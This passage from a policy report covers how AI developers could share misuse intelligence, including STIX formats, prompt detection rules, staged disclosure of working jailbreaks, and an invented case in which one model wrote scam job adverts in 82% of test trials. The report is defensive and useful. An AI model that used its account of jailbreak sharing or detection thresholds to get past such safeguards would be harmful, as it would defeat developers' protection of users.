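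When Li and colleagues compared their results with data from 2016, the fast feeds were mostly still fast and the slow ones still slow, so a bank could reasonably use a feed's past record to decide whether to keep it. An AI developer's record may be less informative, because a new model or classifier can change which misuse the developer detects and how often it raises false alarms. Recipients would need to keep checking the quality of each other's indicators, especially after a major release.

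## What frontier developers should share

When a developer uncovers an operation, it has to decide separately about each item in the case file. It can send the domain of a fake website to every bank within the hour, but the operator's questions about a virus may be too dangerous to put in any feed. Five questions help to sort the items, and the answers here are judgements that an unusual case could change:

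| Artifact | Can a recipient act on it? | How long is it valid? | Does it expose users? | Would a leak help attackers? | Does it reveal trade secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains, server addresses, malware hashes | Yes | Days to years | Rarely | Little | No |
| Fixed prompts that software sends | Yes | Until the operator edits them | Little, after redaction | Depends on the content | No |
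| Prompts that people type | Seldom | Often a single use | Badly | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Detection rules for prompts | Yes | Weeks to months | Little | Yes, by letting them test rewordings | A little |
| Technique records | Yes, but slowly | Years | No | Little | No |
| Working jailbreaks | Yes | Until the developer fixes the flaw | Rarely | Greatly | A little |
| Success rates of attacks | Yes, on similar models | Until the next update | No | Somewhat | A little |
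| Accounts with proven misuse | Yes | Weeks | Yes | Little | A little |
| Accounts under suspicion | Only by investigating | Weeks | Badly | By warning the operator | A little |
| Stolen API keys | Only the issuer can | Until the issuer revokes them | Yes | Greatly | No |
| Biological misuse cases | A few specialists can | Months | Badly | Greatly | A little |
| Findings about dangerous capabilities | Yes | Months | No | Depends on the detail | Greatly |
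| Classifier scores and thresholds | No | Until retraining | Little | Yes | Yes |

A bad answer in one of the last three columns is rarely a reason to send nothing. The developer can often remove the harmful part, such as by replacing a stolen key with its hash, or choose a smaller audience:

| Artifact | Verdict | Form | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains, server addresses, malware hashes | Share at once | Native STIX | Public, or ISAC members while a case is live |
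| Fixed prompts that software sends | Share, unless hazardous | Extension | Other developers, or the public if the malware is public |
| Prompts that people type | Keep, and describe instead | Not shared | None, except a named investigator who asks |
| Detection rules for prompts | Share with an end date | Native STIX indicator; the prompt type needs an extension | Other developers and ISAC members |
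| Technique records | Share | Native STIX | Public |
| Working jailbreaks | Share on request | Other format, encrypted | Developers with similar models |
| Success rates of attacks | Share without the prompt | Extension | Other developers |
| Accounts with proven misuse | Share as a lead | Native STIX | Other developers |
| Accounts under suspicion | Share the conduct, not the name | Not shared | None, except government in an emergency |
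| Stolen API keys | Send the full key to its issuer | Other format | The issuing developer |
| Biological misuse cases | Share the assessment | Narrative report | Specialists at other developers, government |
| Findings about dangerous capabilities | Share the result, not the method | Narrative report | Government and other developers, then a public summary |
| Classifier scores and thresholds | Keep | Not shared | None |

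Where they fit, STIX's native indicators, sightings, opinions, notes and markings are more likely than a new object type to work in another company's software, because OASIS publishes interoperability tests for sharing them.

A developer should also know which team at the other company will read each kind of record, because a fraud analyst can't assess a question about a pathogen. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum warned that information may not reach the people who need it if nobody has the job of receiving it.

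### Prompts or descriptions of prompts

Roccia and McHugh give developers nearly opposite advice about prompts. In the post that the AI Incident Database reprinted, Roccia argues that prompts are central because they are the main way people interact with a model and usually the attacker's way in. A company that knew the attackers' prompts could look for the same patterns in its own AI systems. McHugh advises sharing structured records through STIX "rather than dumping prompts", because attackers can express one intent in any number of ways. HiddenLayer's *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering* acknowledges that prompts are tangible evidence but says they are hard to reuse or compare across systems.

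Unlike a label, the original text of a prompt lets a recipient check the sender's interpretation, test a detection rule and perhaps notice something the sender missed. Roccia didn't have the original text, so he had to write rules for prompts that he and an AI model had guessed.

The main argument against sending prompts routinely is volume. Meserole told Congress that channels for frontier AI risks should favour "signal rather than volume". If six developers each sent the others 10,000 suspicious prompts a day, each would receive 50,000 a day. Reading them at two minutes each would take more than 200 people eight hours.

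However, a developer can't always tell which of its records are important. The Chinese dating studio used several companies' models, and the work each developer saw looked harmless. If every developer had sent only obviously important items, none would have sent anything. A developer could instead keep a list of identifiers for its less important records and let other companies search it during an investigation. Nobody would have to read the records until two companies found a match.

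Roccia and McHugh differ mainly over what a developer should send by default. Roccia's definition of an Indicator of Prompt Compromise, which Anvilogic quotes, covers "patterns or artifacts within prompts", so a rule or a distinctive phrase would qualify. McHugh's record also has a field for the wording.

By default, a developer should share a prompt's text if software sends the same words every time, because the text is then a good indicator. The developer should first check that sharing it is safe. If a person typed the prompt, the default should be to share a detection rule and a technique record instead, and the developer can keep the original for an investigator who asks for it and explains why.

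Companies already exchange some prompts. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, members of Lantern, the programme against child sexual exploitation, shared 983,602 signals that year. About 3% of them, or 32,729, were keywords and generative AI prompts. Deciding what to share is easier for Lantern's members than for AI developers, because a request for sexual images of children is never innocent.

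### Working jailbreaks

A jailbreak that works on one model may also work on another, and the second developer can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. The Frontier Model Forum says that exchanges among its members have supported their efforts to make their models safer.

Each new recipient also adds a risk of a leak, so the forum shouldn't give every new participant the whole collection. If, for illustration, each recipient had an independent 2% chance of leaking a file in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11% with six recipients and about 45% with 30.

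A developer can get most of the benefit by releasing a jailbreak in stages:

1. It sends a record of the technique, the model version, the type of harm and the number of successful trials, without the text.
2. A developer with a similar model asks for the text and names the people who will use it.
3. The sender provides an encrypted file outside the normal feed. Where the test still works, it replaces the harmful request with a harmless one.
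4. The recipient tests the jailbreak on an isolated system, keeps the text out of support tickets and general training data, and deletes it by an agreed date.
5. Once the affected developers have fixed the flaw, they publish a description of the technique.

The same stages work for any other prompt whose text is dangerous, including a fixed prompt found in malware. Because outsiders can guess a short prompt from its ordinary hash, the first record should use a keyed hash, which mixes in a secret that only the participating companies hold.

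This procedure is slow, and an attacker could try a jailbreak on five models in an afternoon. In an emergency, the sender can phone the other developers and complete the first three stages within an hour. If the jailbreak is already circulating on public forums, keeping it secret protects very little, and the sender can send the text directly to the other developers.

### Accounts under suspicion

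An operator banned by one developer may be using another's model the same day, which is a good reason to share names early. OpenAI's early tip helped in the Kenyan case.

But developers often suspect the wrong people, such as the owners of the stolen API keys that the French-speaking hacktivist used. If five other developers had banned those customers, six developers would have made the same mistake.

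The human rights consultancy BSR assessed Lantern for the Tech Coalition and warned that some smaller members might be unable to review every signal by hand before acting on it (*Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment*). Even Lantern's members rarely share account details. The Tech Coalition counted 6,941 pieces of account information in 2025, less than 1% of all signals, while web addresses and hashes made up 96%.

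A developer that only suspects an account of misuse should share indicators of the activity, such as a website, a proxy service or a pattern of requests. It should identify the account to other developers only if its own evidence would justify a ban and points to the account holder rather than someone who stole the account. If there is an immediate threat to someone's life, the developer should report it to the authorities.

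Even in a proven case, the developer can send a hash of an email address instead of the address itself, as it can with prompts. The recipient then compares it with hashes of its own customers' addresses. Both companies have to write addresses the same way before hashing them, for example in lower case. Someone with a large list of leaked addresses could still hash them all and look for matches, so a keyed hash is safer here too.

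### Biological misuse

If one model refuses a question, the user can ask another model, as the platform in the chikungunya case did automatically. A warning could prompt the second model's developer to review such requests together rather than treat each one as routine research.

There are also strong arguments against sharing. A reader may learn something dangerous from the users' requests. Most people who ask advanced questions about viruses are scientists doing legitimate work, and a company without a biologist may not be able to tell them from people trying to build a weapon. A scientist reported to six companies as a possible weapon-maker could lose access to tools their work depends on.

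A written assessment for named specialists is the best compromise. It should describe the pathogen and method only as precisely as they need, and leave out any procedure. It should explain why the case worried the sender, what the innocent explanation would be, and what evidence would settle the question. The specialists can discuss the rest by phone.

It is less clear whom developers should tell in government. An article in War on the Rocks describes several proposals for stronger channels, including a "federal fusion point for AI risk information". Many developers already have channels with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and these are a reasonable place to start. CISA (2025) says its responses to a report can include notifying victims, disrupting attackers' infrastructure and sharing detection tools. These actions would help much more with a hacking campaign than with a question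 about a pathogen.

### Dangerous capabilities

Suppose a developer's tests show that its next model can guide a beginner through most of a dangerous laboratory procedure. Nobody has misused the model yet, so there is no attacker to report. But other developers may soon train models with the same ability, and a government would need time to prepare.

The developer has reasons not to share the finding. Sharing it would show rivals how strong an unreleased model is, and a leak would show attackers which model to try. The prompts that drew out the ability might be as dangerous as the model's answers.

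The Future of Life Institute compared what companies had promised to tell governments, with entries up to October 2025. Anthropic had said it would notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than its ASL-2 security standard. Google DeepMind aimed to share information if a model posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI or Meta.

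The weakness of Google DeepMind's condition is that the company itself decides whether it has mitigated the risk, and officials can't question that decision if they never hear about the model. It would be better for the company to notify them whenever a test crosses an agreed threshold and to describe its safeguards in the same report. The developer can report the model's name, the date, the type of test, and the result with its uncertainty, while withholding the prompts and training details. Other developers need less, often only the type of ability and how to test for it safely.

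### A bundle from Alder AI

In this invented case, a developer called Alder AI sees a script send 6,200 requests through four accounts in November 2026, each for a job advert for a company that doesn't exist. The adverts direct applicants to a website where they must pay a refundable fee for a background check. Two applicants have complained that they paid and never heard back.

One account uses the same email address that the website gives to applicants. Another belongs to a bakery whose API key somebody stole. The remaining two share a proxy with the first, which isn't enough evidence to justify identifying them to anyone else.

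Every request contains the same line listing the fields the advert must include. Alder can use this line as a detection rule without sharing the rest of the prompt.

Alder sends the website's domain to banks and job boards as an ordinary STIX indicator, and sends the following bundle to other developers. The words in square brackets stand for UUIDs. To save space, only the campaign object shows the version, date, author and marking fields. A real bundle would repeat them in the other objects that need them. The recipients already have the extension definitions.

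```json
{
  "type": "bundle",
  "id": "bundle--[UUID]",
  "objects": [
    {
      "type": "identity",
      "id": "identity--[alder]",
      "name": "Alder AI",
      "identity_class": "organization"
    },
    {
      "type": "marking-definition",
      "id": "marking-definition--[terms]",
      "definition_type": "statement",
      "definition": {
        "statement": "Safety and security use only. Check your own logs before acting."
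      }
    },
    {
      "type": "campaign",
      "id": "campaign--[fee-scam]",
      "spec_version": "2.1",
      "created": "2026-11-26T10:00:00.000Z",
      "modified": "2026-11-26T10:00:00.000Z",
      "created_by_ref": "identity--[alder]",
      "object_marking_refs": [
        "marking-definition--[tlp-amber-strict]",
        "marking-definition--[terms]"
      ],
      "name": "Background-check fee scam"
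    },
    {
      "type": "domain-name",
      "id": "domain-name--[site]",
      "value": "apply.example.net"
    },
    {
      "type": "software",
      "id": "software--[model]",
      "name": "Alder-3",
      "vendor": "Alder AI",
      "version": "2026-09-15"
    },
    {
      "type": "observed-data",
      "id": "observed-data--[account-use]",
      "first_observed": "2026-11-03T08:00:00Z",
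      "last_observed": "2026-11-24T17:00:00Z",
      "number_observed": 1900,
      "object_refs": [
        "email-addr--[account-1]",
        "domain-name--[site]",
        "software--[model]"
      ],
      "extensions": {
        "extension-definition--[model-context]": {
          "extension_type": "property-extension",
          "requested_model": "alder-3-latest",
          "identification_basis": "developer log",
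          "outcome": "completed"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "indicator",
      "id": "indicator--[prompt-rule]",
      "name": "Field list in fee-scam requests",
      "indicator_types": ["malicious-activity"],
      "pattern_type": "stix",
      "pattern": "[ai-prompt:value LIKE '%TITLE | CITY | SALARY | REFUNDABLE FEE%']",
      "valid_from": "2026-11-26T00:00:00Z",
      "valid_until": "2026-12-24T00:00:00Z",
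      "confidence": 75
    },
    {
      "type": "relationship",
      "id": "relationship--[1]",
      "relationship_type": "indicates",
      "source_ref": "indicator--[prompt-rule]",
      "target_ref": "campaign--[fee-scam]"
    },
    {
      "type": "relationship",
      "id": "relationship--[2]",
      "relationship_type": "based-on",
      "source_ref": "indicator--[prompt-rule]",
      "target_ref": "observed-data--[account-use]"
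    },
    {
      "type": "relationship",
      "id": "relationship--[3]",
      "relationship_type": "uses",
      "source_ref": "campaign--[fee-scam]",
      "target_ref": "attack-pattern--[mitre-T1683]"
    },
    {
      "type": "ai-behaviour-test",
      "id": "ai-behaviour-test--[UUID]",
      "model_ref": "software--[model]",
      "prompt_refs": ["ai-prompt--[fixed-text]"],
      "setup": "temperature 1.0, no system prompt, no tools",
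      "test_date": "2026-11-25",
      "trials": 200,
      "attempts_per_trial": 1,
      "successes": 164,
      "success_rule": "advert asks applicants for money",
      "grader": "two analysts, who read every reply",
      "extensions": {
        "extension-definition--[behaviour-test]": {
          "extension_type": "new-sdo"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "note",
      "id": "note--[UUID]",
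      "content": "Four accounts. One matches the site's contact address. One used a stolen key. Two share only a proxy, so we do not identify them. Two applicants complained. We do not know who runs the site.",
      "object_refs": ["campaign--[fee-scam]"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The bundle contains only identifiers for the account's email address and the full prompt, not the address or prompt itself. The observed-data object covers only the 1,900 of the account's 6,200 requests that Alder can link to the scam.

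Alder set the rule's confidence to 75, below the Admiralty scale's range for confirmed reports, because no other company has confirmed it. The rule expires after four weeks, since the operator could change the line at any time.

In the behaviour test, Alder's model wrote the fraudulent advert in 82% of trials (95% interval about 76% to 87%). A developer whose model behaves similarly has good reason to search its logs soon. T1683 is MITRE's code for generating content.

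### What Birch AI finds

A second fictional developer, Birch AI, receives the bundle the next day. Its software checks the format and markings and sets the rule to raise alerts without blocking anyone. Birch then searches its last 30 days of records for prompts that contain the field list, customers whose email identifiers match, and any mention of the domain. It can't search the conversations of business customers for whom it keeps no records.

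No customer's email address matches. The rule finds 412 requests from five accounts:

| Accounts | Matching requests | What Birch finds | What Birch does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two new accounts | 290 | A script sends the requests through one proxy, and the adverts name the website | Bans both after review |
| A dental practice | 81 | The same script and website, among ordinary letters to patients | Revokes the stolen key and tells the practice |
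| A training college | 35 | The college charges a refundable course deposit and uses the same public template | Takes no action |
| A fraud-awareness trainer | 6 | The trainer copied the request into a lesson about scams | Takes no action |

False alarms like the trainer's are common. When Google scanned web pages for prompt injections, its early experiments flagged many research papers, educational posts and security articles about the subject.

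Before banning anyone, Birch's analyst has to answer four questions:

- Do Birch's own records show that the account broke Birch's rules?
- Is the account holder responsible, or has someone stolen the key?
- Could research, teaching or a shared template explain the match?
- Would the ban still be justified if Alder's record turned out to be wrong?

A second analyst answers the same questions without seeing the first one's verdict. If the adverts are still going out, Birch can suspend a key for a day while the analysts work, which would inconvenience an innocent customer far less than a ban.

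Birch then returns this sighting:

```json
{
  "type": "sighting",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "sighting--[UUID]",
  "created": "2026-11-30T15:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-11-30T15:00:00.000Z",
  "created_by_ref": "identity--[birch]",
  "object_marking_refs": ["marking-definition--[tlp-amber-strict]"],
  "sighting_of_ref": "indicator--[prompt-rule]",
  "where_sighted_refs": ["identity--[birch]"],
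  "first_seen": "2026-11-09T00:00:00Z",
  "last_seen": "2026-11-27T00:00:00Z",
  "count": 371,
  "description": "Searched 30 days. 412 matches, including 41 false alarms from 2 of 5 accounts."
}
```

The count includes only the requests that Birch connected to the scam. About 90% of the matches were correct, but only three of the five accounts were involved, and one of those belonged to a victim. Birch doesn't identify any of its customers to Alder. Alder can now publish a new version of the rule that also requires the website's name, which would exclude the college.

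If Birch had found nothing, it could have sent a sighting with a count of zero and the number of days it searched. Alder would then have learned that the script probably hadn't reached Birch's models, at least among the customers whose records Birch keeps.

### Poisoned and mistaken records

A dishonest member, or an attacker who has broken into an honest member's systems, could send a rule that matches a rival's customers. The attacker could also withdraw genuine warnings. STIX allows only an object's creator to update or revoke it, but the author field is ordinary text that anyone could forge.

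Digital signatures solve part of this problem. Raucle's *Sigstore for AI Threats* describes a design in which each company signs its own feed, and software ignores any attempt to revoke another company's indicators. An attacker who took over Birch's feed therefore couldn't delete Alder's warning. But signatures can't show that a record is true, and an attacker with Alder's signing key could still send false records. So each recipient needs to be able to switch off a rule locally without waiting for its creator.

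Automated conversion to STIX can introduce errors that a format check would miss. *Trust But Verify* tested whether two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and ChatGPT-4o, could convert 200 indicators. Both produced valid STIX every time, but they sometimes omitted or altered values, especially file hashes. Software should compare every value in an outgoing record with the original log entry, whichever model wrote the record.

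When Birch passes on Alder's warning about a scam, it should forward the original object, with its identifier and author intact, and send a sighting only for matches in its own records. If Birch copies the warning into a new indicator instead, a third developer may think two companies found the scam independently and give the warning too much weight.

Recipients should also record how reliable each sender has been, separately from how believable each record is. The Admiralty system has a grade for each, and dogesec published reusable STIX objects for these grades in April 2026. If a sender's last ten rules caused many false alarms, recipients would then review its next rule more closely, even if the sender gave that rule a confidence score of 95.

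Indicator quality may also vary by language. BSR warned that companies usually have fewer moderators for underrepresented languages, which could make unfounded signals and wrongful action more likely. A prompt rule written in English may produce many more false alarms in Hindi or Swahili. Recipients should count errors separately for each language. Before banning an account, they should have someone who reads the language check the match.

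BSR recommended that Lantern review its signals for quality, collect feedback and consider outside audits. An AI sharing group could have an auditor check a random sample of records each quarter. The sample should include records that led to no action, because auditing only those that led to action would miss most false alarms.

### Correction and appeal

Suppose Alder learns in December that someone had hijacked the email account it tied to the scam. It revokes the observed-data object and sends a note explaining the mistake. TAXII servers don't push the correction to anyone, and a recipient may already have copied the identifier into another system, so Alder should also ask every recipient to confirm that it has seen the note.

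Each recipient then has to find the decisions that relied on the record. This is easy if it saved the STIX identifier with every ban or suspension, and very difficult otherwise. The recipient should review those cases within a fixed period, perhaps two working days, and restore any account that its own evidence doesn't justify banning or suspending.

A customer whom Birch bans should be able to appeal to Birch, because Birch made the decision. Birch should tell the customer in the ban notice which rule the account broke and that information from another company prompted the investigation. Birch may have to delay sharing details that would warn other members of the operation, but it should set a date for disclosing them. An analyst who had no part in the ban should hear the appeal.

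If the customer wins, Birch should correct its sighting and attach an opinion object that disagrees with Alder's indicator. Alder then has to re-examine the evidence and send the result to everyone who received the original indicator. Otherwise the customer might have to dispute the same mistake at five other companies. The Frontier Model Forum considers voluntary channels better suited than formal incident reports to false positives and near misses, so those channels are a natural place for its members to send these corrections.

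According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals it processes. Developers that share indicators should also publish how many bans began with another company's record and how many of those bans they reversed. BSR cautioned that too much openness about Lantern could help offenders manipulate the system and encourage governments to demand user data. It suggested publishing some information and giving more to a selected group. For AI misuse, developers could publish the totals and let independent auditors examine the records behind them.
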